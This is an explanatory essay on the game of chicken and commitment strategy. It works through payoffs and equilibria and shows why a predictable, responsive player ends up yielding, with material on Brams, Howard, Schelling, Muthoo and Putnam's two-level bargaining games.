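# Why a responsive, readable decision procedure loses in the game of chicken

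## What is the game of chicken, and what does it mean to read the other player?

The game of chicken is a two-player model of conflict from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the usual story, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight is the "chicken" and loses face. If neither swerves, they crash, which both dread more than losing face. Political scientists and economists use the game to model standoffs, especially nuclear crises. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove and use it to model animals competing for food or territory.

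Each player wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A player who can convince the other that they will not swerve therefore has an advantage. A player known to swerve in time may be at a disadvantage, even though swerving is the sensible response to an oncoming car.

The comparison with nuclear strategy goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). Russell attacked what John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called brinkmanship, which meant pressing a dispute to the edge of war in the hope that the other side would back down. He likened it to a sport in which two drivers speed toward each other on a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. When one driver leaves the line, the other shouts "Chicken!" as they pass. Russell observed that people thought the drivers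 decadent, yet each side in the Cold War admired the same conduct in its own statesmen. He blamed both sides. He argued that the game might go well a few times, but sooner or later both sides would dread losing face more than annihilation, and neither would turn aside.

### Payoffs and equilibria

The formal version reduces the story to a single choice. Each player picks an action without seeing what the other picks, and the two actions together fix a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much that player wants the outcome. The standing example has these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

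| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs here are 4 for winning, 3 for a draw, 1 for yielding, and 0 for a crash, but any numbers in the same order would make a game of chicken. A player yields by swerving while the other goes straight. If both swerve, the result is a draw and neither has yielded.

A's best reply is always the opposite of B's action. If B swerves, A gets 3 by swerving and 4 by going straight, so A should go straight. If B goes straight, A gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so A should swerve.

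A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Chicken has two in which each player picks a single action. In one, A goes straight and B swerves. A would fall from 4 to 3 by swerving, and B would fall from 1 to 0 by going straight. In the other, A swerves and B goes straight. Both players swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could rise from 3 to 4 by going straight. The crash is not one either, because either player could rise from 0 to 1 by swerving.

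There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the players leave their actions to chance. Suppose B goes straight with probability p. A's expected payoffs are then

- for swerving: 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p
- for going straight: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

The two are equal when p = 1/2. A then has no reason to prefer either action and may as well toss a coin. If the coin is fair, the same calculation leaves B indifferent too. All four cells of the table then come up equally often, so the players crash one time in four, and each gets (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 on average.

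That is a poor result, since both would get 3 if both swerved. But the mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both players use the same strategy, so it is the natural prediction for two strangers with nothing to distinguish them and no shared random signal, such as a traffic light, to settle who goes. A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. A should go straight if A thinks the chance that B will swerve is above one half, and swerve if it is below. This is why players try hard to influence what the other expects of them.

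### Hawk-dove

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price arrived at the same structure in "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), while trying to explain why animals so often settle contests by display and stop short of serious fighting. In their game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses as its opening example, two individuals compete for a resource of fixed value V. A hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove backs off from a hawk and shares with another dove. Lecture notes from Stanford University give the payoffs, here the row player's only:

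| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of the prize and an even chance of the injury, so each expects a payoff of (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, this is negative, and the four payoffs rank V, V/2, 0, (V − C)/2 from highest to lowest. The driving game's payoffs of 4, 3, 1, 0 rank the same way, with hawk as going straight and dove as swerving. If C is smaller than V, the prize outweighs the injury, hawk gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and the game is no longer chicken.

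If the other plays hawk with probability p, hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and dove earns (1 − p)V/2. Setting the two equal gives p = V/C, so hawks become rarer as the harm from a fight grows relative to the prize. When an injury does ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, one contestant in ten plays hawk and two hawks meet one time in a hundred. With V = 2 and C = 4, the probability is one half, as in the standing example. Adding 1 to every payoff in that hawk-dove table, which changes nobody's choice, gives the table on Stanford University's short teaching page *Chicken*, with 3 for winning, 2 for a draw, 1 for yielding and 0 for a crash. The standing example differs from the Stanford table only in its higher payoffs for winning and for the draw.

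Animals don't have to calculate any of this, because V/C can also be the share of hawks in a population where each animal always behaves the same way. If hawks become more common than that, doves leave more offspring than hawks do, and if hawks become less common, hawks leave more.

### How chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma

Intuitions from the more familiar prisoner's dilemma mislead in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each either cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the payoffs T (temptation, for defecting alone), R (reward, when both cooperate), P (punishment, when both defect) and S (sucker, for cooperating alone), with T > R > P > S. Chicken differs only in that the two lowest payoffs are swapped, giving T > R > S > P.

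Swapping the 0 and the 1 in the standing example turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent who swerves, going straight still gets a player 4 instead of 3. Against an opponent who goes straight, it now gets 1, while swerving gets 0. Going straight is now better whatever the other player does (game theorists say that it dominates), so both players go straight and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both swerved.

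In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to aggression is aggression, so a purely self-interested player automatically punishes a defector. Nobody gains by announcing a defection early, since the other player was going to defect anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a version in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and both still defect. In chicken, the best reply to aggression is to give way, so the order of moves matters a great deal. If one driver visibly goes straight first, the other can do no better than yield for a payoff of 1.

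Russell's forecast fits this comparison. If statesmen come to find loss of face worse than annihilation, yielding has a lower payoff than crashing. The game then changes from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides go straight.

### Responsive and readable procedures

To "read" another player can mean finding out what they will do or finding out the rule by which they decide. The difference matters because a player may be good at finding out what others will do while revealing nothing about their own decision rule.

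A decision procedure is responsive if it learns what the other will do and then takes the action that pays best against it. In chicken that means going straight against a player who will swerve and swerving against a player who will go straight. A procedure is readable if the other player can inspect its rule for choosing and verify that rule beforehand. A procedure can have either property without the other:

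| | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | An autopilot with published code: swerve if the other car will go straight, otherwise go straight | A driver who watches the other car and reacts at the last moment, by a rule that nobody else can check |
| **Not responsive** | An autopilot with published code that consists of one instruction, go straight | A driver who made up their mind last night, told nobody, and drives blindfolded |

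The one-instruction autopilot is a constant program, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define as a program that ignores its input and always plays the same action. Anyone can read it, but reading it gives the other player no way to influence it. The blindfolded driver is close to the player in the textbook game, who chooses without knowing the other's choice and whose own choice nobody sees in advance.

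A player is readable only if the other player can check what they will do. A driver can shout that they will never swerve, but the other driver cannot check this, and when the cars are close the first driver will still do better by swerving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for all visible intentions, asking why we should expect a player to carry out an intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it. Its answer is to treat a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and to ask which kind a designer should build. The player then cannot drop the intention at the last moment, because the player is just the algorithm.

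A readable rule also does not always let the reader predict the action. Someone can read the rule "toss a fair coin and go straight on heads" in full and still not know whether the car will swerve.

Real players are partly readable. The philosopher David Gauthier called a player whose intentions are completely visible "transparent". People are at best translucent, while firms and governments can be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Duclaux and colleagues model the intermediate cases by having each player's program assign a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. Under full transparency, it assigns probability 1 to the right program. With no transparency, it assigns the same probabilities whatever the other player has submitted, so the players are playing the original game.

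How readable a rule is also depends on the reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the strategies when the researchers masked the class names, and for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that use chance. These predictions fall short of the verification that the definition requires, but they show that a reader can often predict a strategy's behavior from its code alone.

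### Program games

The cleanest setting for studying readable players is the program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the ordinary payoff table then determines what the players get. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave it a general treatment, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His simplest example, for the prisoner's dilemma, is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

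A set of submitted programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. Duclaux and colleagues prove that programs form such an equilibrium if each one always plays its player's action from one of the two equilibria in which one driver yields. A program that always goes straight and one that always swerves are therefore a stable pair, and reading the code gives neither player a reason to change.

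Programs that respond to each other may never finish running, and the game has no outcome until both do. A designer might well write a program that runs its opponent to find out the opponent's move and then makes the opposite one, which is the responsive rule for chicken. Two such programs can run each other forever, because neither can produce its move until the other has. Constant programs don't have this problem, and Tennenholtz avoids it by allowing only programs without loops, which compare texts and never run one another.

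## Why does the player who reads and responds end up yielding?

Suppose A knows that B is responsive. A can work out where each choice leads:

- If A goes straight, B's best reply is to swerve. A gets 4 and B gets 1.
- If A swerves, B's best reply is to go straight. A gets 1 and B gets 4.

A therefore goes straight and B yields. Of the four outcomes in the table, B's procedure has ruled out the crash and the one where both players swerve. So A runs no risk by going straight and cannot get 3 by swerving.

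A has a first-mover advantage because it fixes its action before B chooses, and B sees that action and responds to it. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither player can see the other's choice, each has an expected payoff of 2. Here A gets 4 and B gets 1. B can always get at least 1 by swerving, so 1 is the lowest payoff A can hold B to when B plays its best reply. Game theorists call this B's minimax payoff, or punishment level.

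B loses because A learns in advance how B will choose. When B does choose, yielding is still the right decision, since crashing would be worse.

### The steering wheel

The usual illustration is a driver who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out the window while the other driver watches. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn told this story in *On Escalation* (1965). He defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and, as The New York Review of Books noted, likened it to the teenagers' game of chicken. Such moves, in which a player gains by giving up options, are central to the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of bargaining.

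Throwing away the wheel leaves A with only one action. It also turns a game of simultaneous choices into one with two stages, as the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment* explains.

In extracts from his book published by the Hudson Institute, the research organization he co-founded, Kahn argues that either side in a crisis could usually win by increasing its efforts, provided that the other side did not match the increase. Each side held back mostly for fear of the other's reaction, rather than because of the drawbacks of escalation itself. If A knows that B will react by giving way, A has no such fear and therefore less reason to hold back.

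### When information has a negative value

In a decision that involves nobody else, free information cannot make a person worse off on average, because they can ignore it. The same is true in chicken if A behaves the same way whether or not B looks. Suppose A goes straight with probability p in both cases. If B looks and then replies, B's expected payoff is 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. If B doesn't look, it is 3 − 2p from swerving and 4 − 4p from going straight, as in the calculation of the mixed equilibrium.

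Looking beats swerving by 1 − p and beats going straight by p, and neither margin is ever negative. If A tosses a fair coin, looking raises B's average from 2 to 2.5. A's average also rises to 2.5, because the two no longer crash.

This holds only while A doesn't know that B is looking. Once A finds out, A stops tossing the coin and always goes straight, so p rises from 1/2 to 1 and B's average falls to 1. B gains half a point by reading A in secret but loses a full point if A knows about it.

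B could avoid the loss by refusing to look, a choice experimenters have studied. But this works only if A can see that B isn't looking. If B wears a blindfold but A thinks B can see through it, A will still go straight.

### The paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter first published in 1983, the political scientist Steven Brams applied the argument to a game of chicken between a human and a "superior being" who knows in advance what the human will choose. The human knows this and goes straight, so the superior being has to swerve. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

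Brams looked for the same effect in other games. There are 78 two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, if games that differ only in the labels of the rows, columns or players count as one. In chicken and five others, neither player has a dominant action, and the superior being's foresight, once the human knows of it, gives the human their best outcome and the superior being an inferior one. All six games have two equilibria in which each player picks a single action, and each player's favorite outcome is one of them. In two further games, the human gets only their second-best outcome, which the superior being ranks even lower. Both would prefer another outcome but cannot reach it.

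The effect is milder in some of these games than in chicken. In one version of the "battle of the sexes", for example, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Each gets 4 for being together at their own favorite place, 3 for being together at the other's favorite, 2 if each goes alone to their own favorite, and 1 if each goes alone to the other's. If A knows that B will follow, A picks A's favorite place and B gets 3. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither can read the other's choice in advance, each expects only 2.5. B therefore does better as a known follower than by guessing, though A gains more, whereas in chicken a known follower does worse than by guessing.

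Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, the second edition of the book that contains the chapter, points out that in many games the superior being does no better than an ordinary player could, so the human cannot tell from the outcome which kind of opponent they faced. In chicken, a superior being who swerves because of its foresight looks the same as a driver who lost their nerve.

Brams thought that the paradox had a solution if the players could change their actions after the first choice. His theory of moves has the players start from one of the four outcomes and take turns to switch or stay. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* notes that the theory uses only rankings, without probabilities or average payoffs. Suppose both players are swerving, for 3 each, and A considers going straight:

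1. A switches to going straight, which gives A 4 and B 1.
2. B switches to going straight too, which gives both 0.
3. A switches back to swerving, which gives A 1 and B 4.
4. B now has their best outcome and stays there.

A farsighted A sees that switching would end with a payoff of 1, so A stays at 3. B's willingness to pass through the crash protects B from that switch.

In *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), the philosopher Jeff Jordan rejects this solution for what he calls normal games. He argues that omniscience remains a disadvantage in those games, and that other divine attributes can be disadvantages too. He also gives a case in which omniscience helps. Players who each try to do what is best for the others can bring about a result that is worse for everyone, and an omniscient player would avoid this mistake.

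Jordan seems to be right about the game in the payoff table, because Brams's solution needs different rules. In step 2, B enters the crash expecting A to leave it. A can do that in a trade dispute or a slow military standoff, but not after two cars have collided. The solution also fails if A has thrown away the steering wheel, because A can then no longer switch in step 3.

### Howard's metagames

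Nigel Howard studied players who respond to one another long before Brams did, in a 1966 paper on "meta-games" and in his book *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) was disappointed that game theorists had not turned to practical applications, but he named Howard as one of a few notable exceptions.

Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, sets out Howard's construction. Take an ordinary game and replace one player's actions with policies, each of which specifies a reply to every action the other player might take. In chicken, B has two actions and A has two actions, so B has 2 × 2 = 4 policies. With the standing payoffs, A's first, the new game looks like this:

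| B's policy | If A swerves | If A goes straight | What A does on learning the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | Goes straight |
| Always go straight | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | Swerves |
| Copy A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | Swerves |
| Do the opposite of A | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | Goes straight |

The responsive policy is to do the opposite of A, which is B's best reply to either move. But if A learns this policy before choosing, A goes straight because B will swerve, and B gets 1, the same as by always swerving. B would get 3 by copying A and 4 by always going straight. Under both of these policies, B would go straight if A did, even though swerving would then be B's best reply, so A swerves to avoid a crash.

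Howard's construction can be repeated by having A choose a policy that specifies an action for each of B's four policies. Suppose A swerves if B's policy is to copy, and goes straight otherwise. B gets 3 by copying and at most 1 with any other policy. A also gets 3 against a copier and could do no better, since if A went straight, B would too and they would crash. Both players swerving is therefore an equilibrium here, although it isn't one in the original game.

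This result depends on what the players believe about each other. Howard's policies do not require either player to have seen the other's choice. Ille examines conflict analysis, a later method based on Howard's work, and notes that it needs strong assumptions to explain why two players would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Each must believe that the other correctly anticipates their choice, and also that the other believes the same, and so on without end. When players can read each other's programs, they can check some of this instead of assuming it.

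Howard later moved away from fixed games. *Drama Theory and Its Relation to Game Theory. Part 2* (Howard, 1994) models negotiations in which preferences and options change because the parties react to "paradoxes of rationality."

### Moving "logically second"

Contributors to online decision theory forums say the responder moves "logically second", meaning that B's choice depends on A's, while A's choice does not depend on what B actually does. This order can differ from the order in which they act. Suppose B can predict A perfectly and seals a choice in an envelope on Monday, and A decides on Tuesday. B acted first but still moved logically second, because B's choice depended on A's.

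The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses an example that Soares and Fallenstein (2015) took from Slepnev. A human and a perfect predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the predictor to foresee a 9 and write 1, since a dollar is better than nothing, so the human writes 9 and gets $9. Writing 10 would be less safe, because the predictor would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

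The human in this example has no steering wheel to throw away. In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that the human had made no binding commitment, and another replied that the human had done something equivalent. Against an ordinary driver, A has to remove the option of swerving and prove it, but against a perfect predictor, A only has to be the kind of player who will go straight, because the predictor will find this out without proof. A cannot bluff, though, because the predictor would also foresee a last-moment loss of nerve.

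The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for going straight to be A's better choice. Suppose B reads A correctly with probability a, and always acts on the reading. If A goes straight, A gets 4 when B is right and 0 when B is wrong, which averages 4a. If A swerves, A gets 1 when B is right and 3 when B is wrong, which averages 3 − 2a. Going straight is better whenever a is above one half, which is also the threshold in the forum post for a smaller version of the number game. B then averages only a, compared with 1 for a perfect reader, because every misreading ends in a crash.

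Some people think a rational player should never be worse off for knowing more, because the player could always choose as if they knew less. On this view, B's mistake is to use the information only to find the best reply, when B could respond in another way, such as copying A. This is a fair criticism of the responsive procedure, but it doesn't help a player who is already known to follow it, or determine who moves logically first when both players want to.

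### What the argument requires

A's commitment has to be irrevocable. If A has a spare steering wheel under the seat and B knows about it, B can go straight and expect A to fit it and swerve, since A would rather get 1 than 0.

B also has to see the commitment in time to swerve. Suppose A throws away the wheel while B is looking elsewhere, and B goes on tossing a fair coin as in the mixed equilibrium. A still averages 2, but the chance of a crash rises from one in four to one in two, and B's average falls from 2 to 0.5. Kahn recognized this problem and the danger that both drivers would throw out their wheels, which makes a race to commit risky.

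B has to see the wheel fly out of the window and understand what it means. B might instead take it for a trick, or think that the car steers itself. But B doesn't need to be certain that the commitment is real. With the standing payoffs, B will yield if the commitment seems more likely than not to be real.

Finally, A needs to know that B responds. Suppose A meets an opponent drawn at random from a population in which a share r are responsive and the rest always go straight, and A cannot tell them apart. If A goes straight, the responsive opponents yield and the others crash into A, so A averages 4r. If A swerves, every opponent goes straight and A gets 1. Committing is therefore better than swerving only if more than a quarter of the opponents are responsive (4r > 1).

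The same procedure can therefore do well or badly depending on how common it is. If fewer than a quarter of players are responsive, A swerves, and a responsive player who meets A goes straight and gets 4. If more than a quarter are responsive, A goes straight and the responsive player gets 1. Being rare no longer protects responsive players if A can identify individual opponents. A can then go straight against the responsive ones and swerve against the rest, so a responsive player whom A can identify gets 1 however rare responsive players are.

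The threshold also depends on how bad the crash is. It equals the difference between the payoffs for yielding and crashing, divided by the difference between the payoffs for winning and crashing. In the standing example, that is (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1/4. If a crash were worth −26 instead of 0, the threshold would be 27/30, and A would need to expect nine opponents in ten to give way. When a crash would be catastrophic, a small share of stubborn players is therefore enough to deter commitments.

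### Games in which reading helps

In matching pennies, reading the other player is an advantage even when that player knows about it. Players A and B each show heads or tails. B wins a point from A if the coins match, and A wins a point from B if they differ. When neither can read the other, both do best by choosing at random, and each averages 0. If B can see A's choice before choosing, B matches it and wins a point every time. A gains nothing by committing to heads, because B would show heads too.

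The reader's average payoff in three games shows the difference. The prisoner's dilemma here is the standing example with its two lowest payoffs swapped.

| | Neither player reads | One reads in secret | One reads and the other knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Matching pennies** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Committing to a move helps a player when the other player's best reply is good for the one who commits. In chicken, B's best reply to A going straight is to swerve, which is what A wants. In matching pennies, B's best reply to any fixed choice makes A lose, so A would do better to choose by a coin toss that B cannot foresee, which would bring both players back to an average of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, going straight is the best reply to either move, so reading the other player's choice changes nothing.

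## How can being unable to concede give a bargainer power?

A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins because he can no longer swerve. Being unable to concede can help someone haggling over a price in the same way. Each bargainer can insist on their own terms or accept the other's. If both insist, there is no deal, which is the equivalent of the crash, and either would have done better by giving in.

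Schelling set out the theory in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it at work.

### The house buyer's bet

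Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, so neither can hold out for a particular price. Whatever price the buyer names, the seller knows the buyer would pay a little more to avoid losing the house, and the buyer knows the seller would take a little less. Schelling concluded that one side eventually concedes because it expects the other won't.

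The buyer can create that expectation with a bet, an enforceable contract with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $16,000 he gains $4,000. At any higher price he gains less than $4,000 from the purchase and loses $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. Once the seller has seen the contract, she can only choose between $16,000 and no sale.

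Schelling compared this kind of commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which is based on the idea that two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times. A committed bargainer gives up that power first and leaves the other bargainer to decide whether the accident happens.

The seller can undo the bet, however, by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party gets nothing from a sale at $16,000, so the small sum is worth taking. The buyer is then free to pay more. To prevent this, the buyer needs a third party who is hard to reach, or so many third parties that buying them all off would cost too much.

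### Narrow mandates and public pledges

A negotiator can also be unable to concede because he lacks the authority. Suppose a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent is in as strong a position as the buyer with the bet. Schelling thought American diplomats gained in the same way when the law fixed their position and Congress would not reconvene in time to change it. If the diplomats were free to make the best deal they could, their counterparts might expect them to concede rather than break off the talks.

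A narrow mandate also protects against threats. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, one might threaten to raise a third tariff purely as punishment. The threat has no effect in the talks if the other country's delegates have no instructions that let them discuss any other product. (Sending an agent who wants different things from the person they represent is another method, because it changes the negotiator's preferences and not just their authority.)

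Public pledges work by giving a bargainer something to lose by conceding. In Schelling's example, a union will insist on a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the firm can pay $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who fails to get close to $2 is incompetent. The officials could then lose their positions if they settled for much less, and management faces a strike that the union can no longer prevent.

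The pledge works only if its audience learns both the opening demand and the final settlement. Management can therefore try to keep the talks secret, or make the settlement hard to compare with the demand, for instance by replacing part of the wage with benefits that have no clear cash value. If management can foresee such a way out, the pledge is weaker from the start. Schelling also thought that a principle, such as raising wages with the cost of living, made a firmer pledge than an odd figure like $2.07½, because nobody would believe that a union could not go a few cents lower.

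Only some bargainers can make a convincing pledge. A union that bargains with many firms can say that a concession to one would weaken it against the others, but a firm with one plant and one union cannot make that argument.

### Being out of reach

Schelling imagined a society in which adding "cross my heart" to an offer makes it final. When two people bargain face to face, the first to say it wins. If they bargain by letter, each is bound on signing but learns of the other's offer only when the letter arrives, so both may sign incompatible offers. A person known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage. The other side can't stop that person from signing by writing first, so it has to avoid making a binding offer or risk losing the deal.

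Threats also depend on communication, because a threat cannot change what its target does if the target never hears of it. The person who made it must then either carry it out for no gain or be caught bluffing. A kidnapper, for example, cannot expect a ransom without a way to contact the victim's family. Schelling suggested that a law confining all of a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred would make kidnapping less profitable, though he admitted that it might be impractical.

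The target has to let the other side know that the line is dead. Suppose that, in the standing example, B will go straight unless B hears that A is committed to going straight. If A commits and sends a message that doesn't arrive, they will crash. Committing is better for A than swerving only if the message has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving, which is the same threshold as for the share of responsive opponents in a population.

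If B cuts the line and A knows it, A swerves and B gets 4. If B cuts it in secret, A expects the message to arrive and commits, and they crash. B would have done better to leave the line open and yield for a payoff of 1. B must also cut the line before A commits. As Schelling put it, being out of town when the messenger brings a threat is no use if the person who made the threat is already bound to carry it out.

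Being unable to comply with a threat gives similar protection. Schelling mentions trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Without the sign, a robber might threaten a driver who cannot comply, and both would be worse off.

### Muthoo's model

Most commitments, like the union's pledge, penalize backing down but don't rule it out. The book chapter *Commitment Tactics* (2009) calls these commitments partial. Muthoo (1996) worked out who gains from them in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*. In his model, two players dividing a sum of money announce their demands at the same time, and each can later accept less at a cost. They then divide the money by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. Each player's gain is how much better off they are than with no deal, after subtracting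 any cost of backing down.

Suppose A and B are dividing $90, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. A loses an extra $3 for every dollar A accepts below A's demand, while B loses an extra $1 for every dollar B accepts below B's. Each dollar conceded therefore costs A $4 in total and B $2.

If both demand $45, they split the money equally, but A can do better by demanding $48. The demands then add up to $93, so one of them has to give up $3. If A gives it up, A is left with 45 − 9 = 36 and B with 45, and the product is 1,620. If B gives it up, A has 48 and B has 42 − 3 = 39, and the product is 1,872. The second product is larger, so the solution gives A the full $48.

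A can keep raising the demand in this way, but only up to a point. If neither player gets their full demand, the product is largest when their final payoffs are in the ratio 4 to 2, the same as their costs of giving up a dollar. The only pair of demands from which neither gains by changing is $60 for A and $30 for B. The table shows what happens if B demands $30 and A asks for more or less than $60:

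| A demands | A's share | A's cost of backing down | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $54 | $0 | $54 | $36 |
| $60 | $60 | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| $72 | $64.50 | $22.50 | $42 | $21 |

Demanding $72 gets A a larger share, but A loses more by backing down from that demand than it gains from the larger share. B also has to give up $4.50, and doing so costs B another $4.50. Together they end up with $63 instead of $90, and A still gets two-thirds of the $63.

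If k is the extra cost per dollar of backing down, A's fraction of the money is (1 + k for A) / (2 + k for A + k for B), which is 4/6 in the example. If B had no cost of backing down, A would get four-fifths, or $72. If B's cost were as high as A's, they would each get $45, so two players who start with equal costs and raise them equally gain nothing. Muthoo proves that, for a wider class of cost functions, a player's share rises with their own marginal cost of backing down, meaning the cost of giving up a little more.

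Neither player incurs any of these costs in equilibrium. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that when the costs are known, commitments in models of this kind change who gets what but waste nothing. The result depends on players pressing their advantage, but in the paper's experiment, people who could commit asked for about half, less than theory predicts.

### Negotiators with a difficult legislature

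Schelling's remark about Congress became known as the "Schelling conjecture", the idea that negotiators do better if they need the approval of a hard-to-please body at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) developed it into a theory of "two-level games", in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and with their own constituents at the same time. He called the set of deals constituents would approve the "win-set".

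Suppose countries X and Y are dividing $10 billion. X's legislature will accept any deal that gives X at least $3 billion, and Y's will accept any that gives Y at least $2 billion, so Y can end up with anything from $2 billion to $7 billion. If Y starts requiring a larger majority, and that majority will accept no less than $5 billion, the range narrows to between $5 billion and $7 billion, which helps Y. But if Y requires unanimity, and the last legislator holds out for $8 billion, no deal can pass in both countries.

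American negotiators used this argument in the 1970s talks over the Panama Canal. The secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. The difficulty was real, and President Carter's staff later offered public works projects and other inducements to win over wavering senators.

However, the other side may doubt whether any deal will pass. Congress's failure to ratify one part of an earlier trade agreement made other countries wary of negotiating with the United States. Putnam argues that a negotiator should therefore try to convince the other side that the proposed deal is certain to pass and that a slightly worse one would fail. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, Carter persuaded the German chancellor that he could not lift controls on American oil prices immediately but could by 1981.

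Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, notes that a smaller win-set can rule out outcomes that are good for the negotiator as well as bad ones. He also objects that most models have the legislature vote only once, on a final offer. Such a legislature doesn't affect the deal if it prefers every possible deal to none. In his model, the legislature can reject an offer and wait for the next, so it can affect the deal even then.

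In one of his examples, two negotiators take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. If each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now, whoever makes the first offer keeps about 53 cents. The result changes if one negotiator needs the approval of a legislature that receives a small part of her share. If the legislature values a dollar in the next round at 99 cents, it loses little by waiting, so her side keeps about 92 cents when she makes the first offer. If the legislature received nothing from either side's offer, it would have no reason to hold out and would not affect the result.

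A legislature can also make both negotiators worse off. In another example, two impatient negotiators disagree on one issue and agree on a second, but a patient legislature wants something different on the second. To satisfy the legislature, one negotiator gives way mostly on the issue where the two agreed. His payoff falls from 10 to 9.7, and the other negotiator's falls from 9 to 8.3.

In international negotiations, both sides often need approval at home. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that if one negotiator is highly constrained and the other only slightly or moderately, the highly constrained one does better than if neither were constrained, and the other does worse. But the opposite can happen if the negotiators lack full information.

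The conjecture has some empirical support. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors studied trade talks between the European Union and the United States and attributed the EU's frequent successes to the institutional arrangements that constrain its negotiators. The evidence is weaker than the formal results might suggest, because the EU is also a very large market and might bargain well without the constraints.

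### Poverty and incompetence

Schelling's claim that weakness is often strength in bargaining applies only to weakness that leaves a bargainer unable to accept worse terms. A buyer who cannot borrow more than $16,000 is in the same position as the buyer with the bet, since neither will pay more. A seller who needs cash by Friday is also short of money, but will accept a lower price because he is unable to refuse it.

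Putnam makes the same point about win-sets, the sets of deals that people at home would accept. The more a failed deal would hurt people, the more deals they will accept, and the easier it is to press their negotiator for concessions. He expects families with two earners to be readier to strike than families with one, and self-sufficient countries to drive harder bargains than dependent ones. He does suggest that a debtor country's leader may get better terms from creditors if their position at home is weak. This advantage comes from the leader's difficulty in getting concessions accepted, not from the country's debt.

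Running out of money can help a bargainer if somebody else has to deal with the consequences. The economist Arthur Smithies used the term "coercive deficiency" for an agency's tactic of deliberately spending its annual budget early, so that its need for more becomes urgent. This works if the government cannot let the agency stop operating. A business cannot put the same pressure on its bank if its collapse would hurt nobody else.

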